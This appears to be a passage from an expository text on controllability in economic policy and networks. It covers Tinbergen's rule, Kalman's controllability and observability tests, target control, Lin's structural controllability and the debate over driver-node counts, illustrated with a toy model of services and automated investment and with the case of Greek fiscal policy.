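Preston's "coupling criterion" for rectangular systems requires at least one instrument to appear in the equation for each mode. When all modes change at different rates, this is the same as the mode-by-mode test described earlier. If an equation contains no instrument, policy cannot affect part of the economy, either directly or indirectly. Preston concludes that policy may fail to solve an economic problem because of the structure of the economy, rather than because officials lack data or skill.

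Preston illustrates this with two targets and one instrument, which could represent a government trying to balance its domestic economy and its foreign payments. The instrument affects only one target directly, but that target affects the other. The system is controllable only if both links are present. In this example, the economy would drift further and further from equilibrium if left alone. The government holds the instrument at one level, then switches it once to another, timing the switch so that the economy passes exactly through equilibrium.

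If the link between the targets is missing, the system may still be stabilisable. But Preston warns against complacency in such cases, because slow adjustment is a main reason for governments to intervene.

A government with many instruments can sometimes steer towards an equilibrium by keeping most of them at their long-run settings and varying only one, or by changing several in fixed proportions so that a single decision sets them all. Preston recommends using more instruments to choose the equilibrium and fewer to steer towards it, since the dynamic problem is much harder to compute. Steering with fewer instruments probably results in a worse path or uses more resources.

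### Reaching a state and holding it

As in the three-variable model, a government may be able to reach a state that it cannot hold. Here is a smaller case, again with invented numbers:

```
x1(t+1) = 0.9 x1(t) + 0.3 x2(t)
x2(t+1) = 0.5 x2(t) + u(t)
```

Let x1 be employment and x2 public investment, both as deviations from a baseline, and let u be the government's yearly decision on investment. A has the rows (0.9, 0.3) and (0, 0.5), and b is (0, 1). The columns of K are b = (0, 1) and Ab = (0.3, 0.5), so the rank is 2. The government can reach any pair of values in two years. Suppose it wants employment to be 3 above the baseline, with public investment back at the baseline:

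| Year | Employment | Public investment | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | -5 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 0 | |

The government reaches its goal in year 2, but employment starts to fall the next year. For employment to stay constant, x1 must equal 0.9 x1 + 0.3 x2, which means x1 = 3 x2. To keep employment at 3, the government therefore needs to keep public investment at 1, with a decision of 0.5 every year. If the government instead invests in repeated bursts, so that employment and investment go through a regular cycle, their averages over the cycle still satisfy x1 = 3 x2.

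The same calculation connects Tinbergen's rule to the dynamic model. Solving the holding condition x = Ax + Bu for x and multiplying by F gives the lasting effect of constant instruments on the targets:

```
z = F (I - A)^(-1) B u
```

The matrix multiplying u is Tinbergen's M for the long run, if I - A is invertible. With both variables as targets, M in this example is the single column (6, 2). It has rank 1, so it fails Tinbergen's rule, although K has full rank. Kalman's test shows which states the government can reach, while Tinbergen's rule, applied to this M, shows whether it can hold the targets at any values it chooses.

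In 1981, Buiter and Gersovitz, in *Issues in Controllability and the Theory of Economic Policy*, defended the dynamic concepts with four propositions:

- Dynamic controllability is a central concept in stabilisation policy.
- The ability to reach a target state may be of economic interest even if the government cannot maintain it.
- Dynamic controllability is of special interest for "historical" models.
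- The conditions for any kind of dynamic controllability differ from Tinbergen's static condition and are weaker.

Some policy goals require reaching a state but not holding it. A country may have to bring its deficit below a limit by a certain date, or a health service may need extra beds for one winter.

### Following a path

A government may also care about the values its targets take in every year on the way to its goal. Point controllability means it can bring the targets to any values on one date, while path controllability means it can make them follow any chosen sequence of values from some date onwards.

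For path controllability, the number of instruments matters again. Each additional year adds one equation for every target and one unknown for every instrument. If there are fewer instruments than targets, the equations eventually outnumber the unknowns and most paths become impossible. In the employment example, the government can make employment follow any path from the second year onwards, but public investment then has to take whatever values that path requires.

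Even path controllability is weaker than Tinbergen's condition. Suppose a tax rebate raises consumption only in the year the rebate increases, because households then get used to it. A constant rebate has no lasting effect, so M is zero and Tinbergen's condition fails. The path is still controllable, because in theory the government can keep consumption 1 above the baseline forever by raising the rebate by 1 every year, although the cost grows without limit.

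A continuous-time model can pass a standard rank test for path controllability even though following the target path would require infinitely large, instantaneous changes in policy. No government can make such changes, so a test for these models must account for which changes in the instruments are possible.

### Greek fiscal policy

Greece could not set its own interest rate or exchange rate when its debt crisis began, because it used the euro. Government spending was one of the few instruments it had left. In *Fiscal Policy Design in Greece in the Aftermath of the Crisis*, Kostarakos calculated how much the government would have had to spend for GDP to grow by 1% a quarter in 2010.

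In the model, consumption depends on past income, private investment depends on recent changes in income, and each spending decision takes effect over three quarters. Kostarakos estimated the consumption and investment equations from 60 quarters of data (1995 to 2009) and assumed a tax rate of 40% and a constant interest rate of 4%. The method, called model matching, first constructs an artificial economy that follows the desired path. It then finds a rule for government spending that makes the model of the Greek economy behave the same way.

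With one instrument, the rule makes GDP follow its target path exactly but sets no target path for debt. Kostarakos instead looks for the version of the rule that increases debt least. The equations allow little choice, because once the GDP path and past spending are known, only one level of spending fits in each quarter, and debt follows from it.

In every simulation, the government had to spend more than it actually did, but debt ended up below its actual level when most of the money reached the economy quickly. Kostarakos concludes that expansionary policy at the start of the crisis could have raised growth and reduced debt relative to GDP.

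This conclusion depends on the government being able to borrow the money. Kostarakos writes that Greece had no fiscal space for such a policy when the crisis hit, but the model puts no limit on borrowing and holds the interest rate constant. The estimated effect of income growth on investment is also imprecise, at 0.81 with a standard error of 0.44, so the data are compatible with almost no effect.

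Robert Lucas raised the more general objection in 1976 that people adjust their behaviour when they expect a different policy, so coefficients estimated under the old policy may no longer hold. Acocella and colleagues reply that these reactions generally cannot cancel a policy's effects completely.

Kostarakos and Kotsios (2017), in *Feedback policy rules for government spending*, modelled a government that could make both GDP and debt follow chosen paths exactly by using two instruments, public investment and general spending on things like wages and benefits. They assumed the model's coefficients rather than estimating them, and started from an economy in a severe downturn. In one scenario, general spending had to fall by 10%. In another, it had to fall by almost 34% while public investment rose by 48.8%, which they consider politically infeasible.

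The paper attributes the larger changes to a slower government response. However, the values listed for its "immediate response" case show only 20% of investment money spent in the first period and 60% two periods later. This contradicts the label and makes the conclusion about speed doubtful.

The two instruments are also less independent than they look. In the equations, a unit of either adds equally to government outlays and, eventually, to demand. They differ only in timing, because investment takes longer to reach the economy. If both are held constant, the two instruments have the same effects on GDP and debt, so they count as one under Tinbergen's rule. To keep their effects different, the government has to keep raising or keep lowering investment, much as it has to keep raising the tax rebate. This may work for the four to six quarters that Kostarakos and Kotsios have in mind, but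 not for decades.

Under the European Union's current fiscal rules, the main constraint on a government is a ceiling on the growth of its net expenditure, which excludes items such as interest payments and spending funded by new taxes. A ceiling takes away an instrument only when it binds. In 2025, Greece reported that its net expenditure fell by 0.3% in 2024, well below the recommended ceiling of 2.6% growth. Even a binding ceiling restricts only one combination of spending and taxes, so the government could still shift money from wages to investment or raise taxes to pay for more spending.

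### One interest rate for prices and financial stability

Economists still disagree about whether central banks should use their main interest rate to protect financial stability as well as control inflation. Buiter (2014) wrote that because governments would not or could not use fiscal policy against downturns, monetary policy was the only stabilisation tool left. In Tinbergen's terms, political constraints had removed an instrument, so the remaining one had to serve more goals.

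The goals of low inflation and stable banks conflict when inflation is high and banks are weak. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank in California failed after rising interest rates had reduced the value of its bonds. The US Federal Reserve used a separate instrument for each goal that month, raising its interest rate again to fight inflation and offering emergency loans to banks.

Some economists want to make this division permanent. They would set the interest rate to control inflation, and use capital requirements for banks and limits on mortgage lending to prevent financial crises. Others object that such rules miss lenders outside the banking system, whereas the interest rate affects nearly everyone who borrows. They would sometimes raise the rate to restrain a lending boom, even if inflation then fell below its target.

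The disagreement is partly about the rank of M. Interest rates and lending limits both restrict credit. If they affected inflation and financial risk in the same proportions, they would count as one instrument. This seems unlikely, since a limit on mortgages should affect house prices much more than food prices. But if the proportions are similar, a central bank may need to make large, opposite changes to the two instruments, as in the example with spending and tax cuts.

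The euro area is also short of instruments, because it has one interest rate for about twenty countries with different inflation rates. If every country responded to that rate in the same way, the European Central Bank could raise or lower average inflation but not reduce the differences between countries. Countries would have to address those differences with national instruments, such as budgets and lending limits.

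## Steering only the outcomes people care about

Kalman's test covers every state variable, but most policies require control over only the outcomes people value. For example, people may want good schools and affordable homes without caring how much any particular industry invests.

Steering every variable can take much larger decisions than steering only the outcomes people care about. In the three-variable model with c = 0.1, raising services by 1 in three years took decisions of -20, 30 and -11.2 because the other two variables had to return to the baseline. If the legislature cares only about services, decisions of 0.95, 0.68 and 0 are enough, though they leave the allocation 0.73 above the baseline and automated investment 0.21 above it. Control engineers often measure effort by the sum of the squared inputs, which they call energy. Here it falls from about 1,425 to 1.35.

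Klickstein, Shirin and Sorrentino (2016), in *Energy Scaling of Targeted Optimal Control of Complex Networks*, found the same effect in simulations. In a three-node example, the energy fell from 382 to 66.3 when they prescribed the final value of one node instead of all three. In larger networks, the energy needed for the hardest goals fell roughly exponentially as they removed targets without changing the inputs. However, about half the nodes in these networks had their own input, far more than a government could expect.

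### The rank condition for targets

A system is output controllable if, from any starting state, some sequence of inputs brings the targets z = Fx to any chosen values in finite time. The word "output" dates from applications in which the steered quantities were also the measured ones, but the definition works for any F. Network researchers usually speak of target controllability, especially when each target is a single state variable. Montanari, Duan and Motter (2023), in *Target Controllability and Target Observability of Structured Network Systems*, give the condition as:

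```
rank(FK) = rank(F)
```

The inputs can add any weighted sum of K's columns to the state, so they can add any weighted sum of FK's columns to the targets. If F has two independent rows, the targets can vary in two independent directions, and the columns of FK have to span both. If FK has a lower rank than F, some combination of the targets is zero in every column of FK, and no policy can move it. When F is the identity matrix, every state variable is a target, and the condition that FK and F have equal rank becomes Kalman's.

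At the model's base values, where c = 0, the columns of K are (0, 1, 0), (0.5, 0.6, 0) and (0.7, 0.36, 0). If people care only about services, F = (1, 0, 0) and FK = (0, 0.5, 0.7). FK has rank 1, the same as F, so the legislature can steer services even though it cannot influence the automated sector.

The model's equations give the decision it needs:

```
x1(t+2) = 0.64 x1(t) + 0.7 x2(t) - 0.1 x3(t) + 0.5 u(t)
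```

Suppose services stand at 10, the allocation at 4 and automated investment at 5. A decision of 2.6 leaves services at 10 two years later, and a decision of 6.6 raises them to 12. By repeating this calculation every year, the legislature can make services follow any path from the second year onwards, which is more than the rank condition guarantees.

### Target control of networks

*Target control of complex networks* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2014) examines how many nodes in a large network somebody has to act on directly to steer a chosen few. The nodes that receive inputs are called drivers. The paper proves that in a network without loops, one driver can control a set of targets if its path to each target has a different length. An input then reaches each target after a different number of steps, so the controller can use a different past input to steer each one. Two targets at the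 same distance would receive the same input at the same time.

In their seven-node example, controlling the whole network takes three drivers, but one driver can control five of the nodes. That single driver needed inputs in the hundreds to move its five targets from 0 to 10, whereas three drivers moved all seven nodes the same distance with inputs of a few units. With one driver, the nodes also swung far outside the 0 to 10 range on the way, and the two untargeted nodes ended up at values nobody had chosen.

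For networks that need several drivers, Gao and colleagues' algorithm works backwards from the targets. It pairs as many targets as possible, each with a different node that feeds into it. Any unpaired target becomes a driver. The nodes paired with the other targets become the new targets, and the procedure repeats until no unpaired targets remain.

The paper applied this method to 19 real networks and compared the results with a proportional standard, by which steering 30% of the nodes would take 30% of the drivers needed for the whole network. The number of drivers fell furthest below this standard in the nervous system of a roundworm, when the targets were neighbouring neurons. Only two of the networks described people, one of trust among 32 college students and one among 67 prison inmates. Controlling everyone would take 6 drivers among the students and 9 among the inmates. For randomly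 chosen targets, both networks needed on average about 0.9 drivers more than the proportional number, and for connected groups they needed close to that number. This is weak support for the idea that a few drivers are enough to steer selected parts of a society. The calculation also uses only the pattern of links, assumes linear dynamics, and includes no measurement of a student's "state".

Later work has improved the method. Someya, Akutsu and Nacher (2024), in *Target control of linear directed networks based on the path cover problem*, point out that heuristics based on path lengths do not guarantee the smallest set of drivers, and offer a fast algorithm that covers the targets with paths instead. *Quiver Semistability and Structured Kalman Decompositions for Networked Linear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives a fast test for networks whose nodes each have several state variables, such as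 regions with their own employment and prices. The test can rule out target control but cannot confirm it. *Structural Controllability of Large-Scale Hypergraphs* (2026) extends target control to connections that join more than two nodes, which would suit decisions that several parties make together.

Another option is to change how a few nodes work internally. *Obtaining Structural Network Controllability with Higher-Order Local Dynamics* (Peruzzo, Baggio and Ticozzi, 2025) shows that giving some nodes extra internal state variables can make a network output-controllable without new links or inputs. If one of the two identical regions with equal grants spread each grant over two years, the national government could bring the regions to different levels, at least briefly. This does not help with nodes that the inputs cannot reach.

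The best places to intervene can also depend on the choice of targets. Sato (2025), in *Controllability Allocation Scores for Targeted Network Intervention*, calculates how to divide a fixed amount of intervention among the available inputs. The best division for a few targets can differ fundamentally from the best division for the system's whole state. A ranking of a country's most influential institutions would therefore depend on which outcomes it was meant to cover.

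### A growing sector and a capped budget

Now let automated investment grow by 5% a year from a starting value of 1 (d = 1.05), with c still at zero. The legislature wants to hold services at 2.5, which requires an allocation of 1. The allocation stays at 1 if 0.6 - 0.2 x3 + u = 1, so each year's decision has to be:

```
u = 0.4 + 0.2 x3
```

Suppose the largest decision the legislature can make is 5. It can then offset automated investment of up to 23. If b falls from 1 to 0.5, each decision has half its former effect, so the legislature needs u = 0.8 + 0.4 x3 and can offset only up to 10.5.

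| Year | Automated investment | Decision needed, b = 1 | Decision needed, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 20 | 2.65 | 0.93 | 1.86 |
| 40 | 7.04 | 1.81 | 3.62 |
| 48 | 10.40 | 2.48 | 4.96 |
| 49 | 10.92 | 2.58 | 5.17 |
| 64 | 22.70 | 4.94 | 9.88 |
| 65 | 23.84 | 5.17 | 10.34 |

Control fails in year 65 with b = 1 and in year 49 with b = 0.5. In both cases, FK has rank 1 in every year, even after control has failed.

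Households would have little warning. With b = 1, services stay at exactly 2.5 until year 66, because a decision takes two years to reach them. If the legislature keeps spending the maximum, services fall to 2.4 in year 67 and below the baseline in year 72. Doubling the cap to 10 would extend control only to year 79, as would slowing the growth of automated investment from 5% to 4%.

The legislature's rule cancels the effect of automated investment where it enters the public budget. *Geometric Control Theory Over Networks* (Lebon and Altafini, 2025) gives a general method for this kind of shielding, which finds the smallest set of nodes where inputs can block or cancel every path from a disturbance to the targets. The paper leaves stability aside because a designer can restore it by making each variable damp its own deviations strongly enough. The legislature cannot add such damping to automated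 investment, because none of its instruments affects that investment. To apply its rule, the legislature also needs to know the level of automated investment every year.

*Unified Eigenvalue–Eigenspace Criteria for Functional Properties of Linear Systems* (Fernando, 2026) defines a stricter property, intrinsic functional controllability, which can be used to detect the problem. It requires control of the targets and everything that feeds into them. Services depend on the allocation, and the allocation depends on automated investment, so the inputs would have to reach all three. They do not when c = 0, so the model fails this test. A milder version, intrinsic functional stabilisability, allows influences that the inputs cannot reach, provided those influences die out by themselves. Fernando states it for continuous time, but the same idea applies to yearly steps. The model then passes at d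 = 0.9 and fails at d = 1.05, although the rank of FK is the same in both cases.

A controller can sometimes safely ignore the rest of the system. In Fernando's example, a spacecraft loses one of its three thrusters, and a controller designed for the full state becomes unstable. But motion along the lost axis does not affect the other two, so a controller designed only for those two continues to work. In the model, the legislature can ignore automated investment only for a while, because that investment competes with household spending. Sato derives error bounds for a similar approach, a reduced model containing only the target nodes. The errors depend on how strongly the remaining nodes affect the targets and how fast the system grows. In tests on brain networks from 88 people, the reduced model was accurate over short periods, but over long ones its accuracy depended on the measure of controllability.

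Even the stricter tests do not account for the cap. At d = 0.9 the model is intrinsically stabilisable, but if automated investment starts at 30, holding services at 2.5 requires a decision of 6.4 in the first year.

### Who chooses the targets

The result of the rank condition depends on who chooses the targets in F. If people also want a say over the size of the automated sector, F gains the row (0, 0, 1), and FK gains a row of zeros. There are now two targets, but the rank is still 1, so the same society fails the condition. Deleting targets can turn a fail into a pass but never the reverse, so a government that wants a favourable result can easily get one by leaving targets out.

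A badly chosen total can be worse than a missing target. Suppose the government targets services plus automated investment, a crude version of GDP. F is then (1, 0, 1), and FK is again (0, 0.5, 0.7), so the condition holds. Let automated investment grow from 1 by 5% a year as before, and let services start at 2.5 and the allocation at 0.9. The legislature can keep the total at exactly 3.5 with u = 0.56 - 0.025 x3, which never exceeds 0.54. Services then shrink as automated investment grows, and fall below the baseline by year 26. With decisions limited to between -5 and 5, the legislature could hold this total for 110 years but services for only 64, so a government judged by its own target has more control if it lets services collapse than if it protects them.

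Fernando's condition for functional controllability, as distinct from intrinsic functional controllability, requires F to consist only of directions that the inputs reach. The services target meets this condition, but the total does not because it includes automated investment.

Averages can hide conflicts between groups in the same way. In the two-region example, the average level of services passes the test, but the levels in the two regions fail it when treated as separate targets. A national government that reports only the average would appear to be in full control, though people in the poorer region would have good reason to dispute that.

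Some conflicts remain even when every target passes. Households might want services at 2.5 while taxpayers want the allocation at zero. With c = 0, the legislature can reach both on the same chosen date, but it cannot maintain them, because services of 2.5 need a lasting allocation of 1. At least one group must therefore accept a level other than the one it wants.

People also change their minds about which outcomes they care about. Chin and colleagues hold that an entity in control must be able to keep setting and resetting its goals, including the smaller goals that serve larger ones. A government therefore has reason to keep influence over variables that nobody wants to steer yet, particularly if those variables are growing.

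Suppose voters in the model come to want a limit on the automated sector, and the legislature introduces a tax that can reduce automated investment by at most 1 unit a year. If the tax starts in year 61, it can stop the growth, because automated investment is 19.6 and would grow by 0.98. In year 62, services are still exactly on target, but automated investment is 20.6 and would grow by 1.03, which is more than the tax can offset. A tax introduced then would delay the loss of control over services from year 65 to year 96 but not prevent it.

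## Testing when only the connections are known

For most societies, analysts know only what affects what, but not how strongly. In 1974 the engineer C.-T. Lin worked out how much of Kalman's controllability test can still be used in that case.

### Lin's test

Lin kept the zeros in A and B and treated every other coefficient as a free number. A system is structurally controllable if at least one choice of these numbers gives the controllability matrix K full rank. Liu and Barabási explain that almost every other choice then gives K full rank too.

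The three-variable model shows why. Let p be the share of services that persists into the next year and q the effect of the allocation on services. Then:

```
det K = -q c (d - p) b^3
```

This is zero only if a connection is missing (q, c or b is zero) or if d exactly equals p. *Minimal Sufficient Conditions for Structural Observability/Controllability of Composite Networks via Kronecker Product* (Doostmohammadian and Khan, 2019) defines "almost every" to mean that the result fails with probability zero when the coefficients are drawn at random.

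Lin also showed how to get the answer from a diagram, without arithmetic. Each state variable and each input is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the first directly affects the second. The system is structurally controllable exactly when both of these conditions hold:

- A path of arrows leads from some input to every state variable.
- There is no dilation, meaning a set of state variables with fewer nodes feeding it than it has members. Inputs count as feeding nodes, and so do members of the set that feed themselves or each other.

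With c = 0, the three-variable model fails the path condition. Arrows lead from the legislature's decision to the allocation and on to services, but no arrow leads from any of these to automated investment.

Suppose the government sets the budget of a national agency, which divides it between two regional offices that spend all their funds within the year. The two offices form a dilation because only one node, the agency, feeds them. If the north gets 60% and the south 40%, the north always has 1.5 times as much as the south. Different percentages would change this ratio, but the government still could not choose the two amounts independently. If the northern office may carry part of its funds over to the next year, it also feeds itself, so two nodes feed the pair and there is no longer a dilation. The government can then bring the two offices to any pair of amounts by varying the agency's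 budget from year to year.

A system that fails Lin's test is uncontrollable whatever the strengths of its connections, provided that the connections missing from the diagram are also absent from the system. Here the result depends on whether there is an arrow from the allocation to automated investment, and the earlier estimate of c, 0.02 with a standard error of 0.03, does not settle that.

### Finding the fewest drivers

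Lin's test applies to inputs that somebody has already chosen. In *Controllability of complex networks* (2011), Liu, Slotine and Barabási looked for the smallest number of inputs that could control a given network. Trying every combination of nodes would take too long in a large network, but they proved that a method called maximum matching gives the answer quickly.

The method selects as many arrows as possible, with the restriction that no two selected arrows may start at the same node or end at the same node. Any node without a selected arrow pointing to it is a driver and needs its own input. If N is the number of nodes and M the number of selected arrows, the number of drivers is:

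```
N_D = max(N - M, 1)
```

In a chain of ten people who each instruct the next, the method selects all nine arrows, and the person at the top is the only driver. If one manager instructs nine employees who influence nobody, the method can select only one arrow, so there are nine drivers. The manager can move all nine employees together, but cannot control the differences between them.

The formula counts separate input signals. One signal may have to go to several nodes, so the number of people or institutions to influence directly can be larger than the formula's result.

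Liu and colleagues applied the method to 37 real networks. They thought one might expect social networks to need many drivers, because people seem to resist control, and gene networks to need few, because their purpose is to control the cell. The gene networks turned out to need inputs at about 80% of their nodes, while several social networks had some of the lowest shares:

| Network | Nodes | Links | Share of drivers |
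|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of a manufacturing company | 77 | 2,228 | 1.3% |
| Staff of a consulting company | 46 | 879 | 4.3% |
| Users of the news site Slashdot | 82,168 | 948,464 | 4.5% |
| Mobile phone users | 36,595 | 91,826 | 20.4% |
| Political blogs | 1,224 | 19,025 | 35.6% |
| Users of the review site Epinions | 75,888 | 508,837 | 54.9% |
| Wikipedia votes | 7,115 | 103,689 | 66.6% |
| Ownership of US companies | 7,253 | 6,726 | 82.0% |
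| Yeast gene regulation (largest map) | 4,441 | 12,873 | 96.5% |

In the manufacturing company, 1.3% of the nodes is one person. Liu and colleagues concluded that a few individuals could in principle control a whole social system. Their figures only partly support this, since the Wikipedia and ownership networks need inputs at most of their nodes.

Much of the variation comes from the number of links. The manufacturing company has about 29 outgoing links per person, so it is easy to find a selected arrow for everyone. The ownership network has fewer links than companies. Liu and colleagues also shuffled the links while keeping each node's incoming and outgoing counts the same. In most networks the share of drivers hardly changed, but in Slashdot it rose from 4.5% to 27.8%.

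The number of links also depends on how researchers collect the data. A survey that asks employees whom they ever consult will produce more links, and therefore fewer drivers, than one that asks who gives them orders. Some of the difference between the companies and the websites may come from such choices.

### Objections to the driver counts

The first objection came from biology. In *Few inputs can reprogram biological networks*, Müller and Schuppert (2011) pointed out that experimenters had turned one type of cell into another by changing five or fewer genes out of about 30,000. In a reply printed with the objection, Liu and colleagues wrote that moving a cell between its stable types is easier than bringing it to any possible state. They also wrote that the gene maps were very incomplete, and estimated that with ten times as many links, the share of drivers would fall from 80% to about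 11%. Unrecorded relationships likewise make a society look harder to control than it is.

A more basic objection is that Liu and colleagues' equations keep a node's value constant unless another node or an input changes it, or the data include a link from the node to itself. Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011), in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, argue that most real quantities fade or grow by themselves. If so, every node has a link to itself, and the matching method can select all these links at once. Every node then has a selected arrow pointing to it, so one input is enough for any network. The number of drivers for the ownership network would fall from nearly 6,000 to one.

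In their proof, one input connects to every node. Because Lin's coefficients are free, the links between nodes can be set to zero and each node can be made to fade at a different rate. Each node is then a separate mode that the input affects, so the system is controllable, and it stays controllable for almost all other values of the coefficients. The input can also connect to fewer nodes, as long as paths lead from those nodes to all the others.

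Cowan and colleagues called this conclusion unreasonable and impractical. They used it to argue against applying structural controllability in this way, not to claim that real networks are easy to control. They also noted that the number of inputs still limits how many quantities a controller can hold at chosen levels, which is Tinbergen's point about policy instruments.

Liu and Barabási accept the mathematics, which follows from the matching theorem, but reject the assumption that all self-links have independent strengths. If every node keeps the same share of its value, the self-links don't change the rank of K. For example, if both regional offices carry over 30% of their funds, their amounts stay in a fixed ratio if they start in it, just as when they carried over nothing. If one carries over 30% and the other 40%, the government can choose both amounts.

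When all the coefficients are known, the minimum number of inputs needed to control the system equals the largest number of independent modes that change at the same rate. The dispute is therefore partly about how often different parts of a system change at the same rate, which a diagram of the connections does not show.

The number of drivers also changes if the state variables belong to the links instead of the nodes, as Nepusz and Vicsek (2011) proposed in *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks*. This model suits networks in which people tell different things to different contacts. The drivers are mainly nodes with more outgoing than incoming links. In the office with one manager and nine employees, the number of drivers falls from nine to one, although the manager has to send nine separate messages. Gene regulation networks, which were among the hardest to control in Liu and colleagues'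 study, become particularly easy to control.

Gates and Rocha (2015), in *Control of complex networks requires both structure and dynamics*, tested the predictions of structural controllability on networks whose nodes are either on or off. In one three-node network, the first node feeds the other two, and the second also feeds the third. Structural controllability predicts that the first node can control the whole network. This was right for only 8 of the 64 possible sets of rules for how the nodes respond. Even among the 20 sets in which every link mattered, it was right for only 4.

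They also studied published models of living cells. For the yeast cell cycle, the structural method predicted that one variable would be enough to control the network, but changing it gave access, on average, to only about 2% of the possible configurations. For a fruit fly model, the method predicted sets of four variables. These were too few for full control, since none of the sets could reach more than about 7% of all configurations, but more than necessary for moving the model between any two of its long-run patterns, which took only three variables.

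Lin's theorem is about linear systems, so these results do not contradict it, but they cast doubt on applying it to institutions that follow on-off rules. For example, if a bill needs the approval of two chambers, the diagram has an arrow from each chamber to the law, but the first chamber's vote has no effect when the second votes no. Tests for nonlinear systems must account for such rules.

Later research on on-off networks has concentrated on moving a system between its existing long-run patterns. *Difficult control is related to instability in biologically inspired Boolean networks* (Daniels and Borriello, 2024) reports that the number of nodes a controller has to act on usually depends on how many such patterns exist, not on the size of the network. The rare networks that require control of most nodes tend to have unstable fixed points.

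### The effort of steering from a few nodes

In *Spectrum of controlling and observing complex networks*, Yan, Tsekenis and colleagues (2015) studied how much energy it takes to control a network, where energy is again the sum of the squared inputs. If every node has its own input, the energy needed in the hardest direction grows more slowly than the number of nodes. If only one node has an input, it grows exponentially, and adding ten people to the network would multiply the energy by about 22,000.

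Liu and Barabási report that, for intermediate numbers of drivers, the maximum energy needed for control grows exponentially with the number of nodes per driver. The manufacturing company has 77 nodes per driver and the ownership network has about 1.2. If the same law holds for these networks, the company, which one person could supposedly control, is much harder to steer from its minimum set of drivers than the ownership network is from its own.

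Liu and Barabási also describe Sun and Motter's finding that, when there are fewer inputs than state variables, the path that takes the least control effort to reach a nearby state often makes a long detour. The legislature's plan in the three-variable model, which cut the allocation by 20 to raise services by 1, is a small example. Sun and Motter also found that, in large networks, computed control signals always failed when the number of inputs was below a certain minimum, even if the system was controllable in theory.

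*On Submodularity and Controllability in Complex Dynamical Networks* (Summers, Cortesi and Lygeros, 2014) describes driver counts as crude and sometimes misleading. It suggests choosing a fixed number of inputs to get the best value of an energy-based measure, such as the volume of states that one unit of energy can reach. For several of these measures, each extra input helps less as the number of inputs grows. If such a measure is also increasing, adding the most useful input at each step is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the greatest possible improvement. But calculating these measures requires knowing the strengths of the connections, and Lin's approach was meant for cases where nobody knows them.

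### Exact coincidences in societies

When c is nonzero, the three-variable model is structurally controllable. The legislature's decision reaches the allocation, which feeds both services and automated investment. Each of those two variables also feeds itself, so three nodes feed the pair and there is no dilation. But the model's rank still falls to 2 when d = 0.8, the coincidence described earlier.

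A stricter property, strong structural controllability, requires full rank for all nonzero connection strengths. The model would have this property if the legislature's only instrument were a tax on automated firms, because automated investment affects the allocation, which affects services, but it does not if the only instrument is the allocation. The tax would be an awkward way to help households. At the base values, a tax that reduced automated investment by 1 would raise the allocation by 0.2 a year later and services by 0.1 the year after that.

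Lin's test assumes that an exact match such as d = 0.8 will almost never happen by chance. But in societies, laws and shared rules make many coefficients equal by design. Suppose a thousand households start with the same savings and receive the same benefit, each unit of benefit adds one unit to savings, and every household keeps 60% of its savings each year. As with the two identical regions, the legislature cannot make any two households' savings differ. If each household has its own node and self-link, the diagram passes Lin's test, yet K has rank 1 instead of 1,000.

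Real households are not identical, but small differences do little to help the government control their savings separately. Suppose one household keeps 60% of its savings each year and another keeps 61%. In theory, the government can raise the second household's savings by 1 and leave the first's unchanged, but it has to pay both households 100 in one year and take back 60 the next.

Few people would want the legislature to have more control in this case. Equal treatment under the law is meant to stop a government from using general rules to single out individuals. A government that wants to help one group can give that group a separate benefit, which adds an input.

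Fixed totals also tie coefficients together. If a parliament has 600 seats, one party can gain a seat only if another loses one. A diagram with an arrow from campaign spending to each party's seats may pass Lin's test even though spending cannot change the total.

Equal influence between people can have an even larger effect on the number of drivers. In a group of 77 people who all influence each other, the matching method gives one driver if the strengths of influence are free to differ. If the strengths are all exactly equal, 76 of the group's modes change at the same rate, so controlling the group takes 76 inputs.

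## Testing whether the measurements reveal the state

To offset automated investment that nobody measures, the legislature must infer its level from other figures. Kalman's observability test determines whether the available record contains enough information to infer that level.

### Deriving the rank condition

Suppose a statistical office doesn't know the starting state x(0). In the first three years it observes:

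```
y(0) = C x(0)
y(1) = CA x(0)   + CB u(0)
y(2) = CA^2 x(0) + CAB u(0) + CB u(1)
```

If the office knows the inputs, it can calculate their effects and subtract them from the measurements, which leaves Cx(0), CAx(0) and CA^2x(0). The observability matrix O consists of the blocks C, CA, ..., CA^(n-1) stacked vertically. The first n adjusted measurements, stacked in the same order, therefore equal O x(0).

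If two starting states produce the same record, their difference v satisfies Ov = 0. When O has rank n, the only solution is v = 0, so only one starting state fits the record. When the rank is lower, some nonzero v also satisfies the equation, and x(0) and x(0) + v produce the same record. Waiting longer does not help, because by the Cayley-Hamilton theorem every later block is a linear combination of those already in O. A system is therefore observable exactly when O has rank n. Anyone who knows the starting state and the inputs can then calculate the present state from the model.

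In continuous time, the measurement's successive rates of change replace its values in successive years. *Observability and Controllability of Nonlinear Networks* derives the same matrix from these rates of change.

### Inferring automated investment from services

Suppose the office measures only household services, so C = (1, 0, 0). In the three-variable model:

```
      [ 1      0      0    ]
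O  =  [ 0.8    0.5    0    ]        det O = 0.25a
      [ 0.64   0.7    0.5a ]
```

At the base value a = -0.2, the rank is 3, so three years of service figures are enough to recover the state. In the model's first example, services were 10, 10 and 9.2, and the legislature's first decision was 1. The first two figures imply an initial allocation of (10 - 0.8 × 10) / 0.5 = 4, and the last two imply that the allocation fell to 2.4 a year later. Without automated investment, it would have been 0.6 × 4 + 1 = 3.4, which is 1 higher. Each unit of automated investment lowers the next year's allocation by 0.2, so automated investment must have started at 5, which matches the example's starting value.

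These steps combine into one formula:

```
x3(0) = -4.8 y(0) + 14 y(1) - 10 y(2) + 5 u(0)
```

The weights are large, so an error of only 0.1 in the last figure changes the estimate by 1.

If a = 0, automated investment has no effect on the allocation or on services. The last column of O is then zero, and no record of services, however long, would reveal anything about automated investment. This does not harm households that care only about services, because automated investment does not affect services. But households may care about other things that the sector affects, and a may not stay at zero.

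### Duality with controllability

Swapping the rows and columns of a matrix gives its transpose. Replacing A with its transpose and B with the transpose of C gives a "dual" system, whose controllability matrix is the transpose of O. A matrix and its transpose have the same rank, so the original system is observable exactly when its dual is controllable. Kalman called this the Principle of Duality. He also showed that the classical problem of separating a signal from noise is the dual of holding a system near a desired state.

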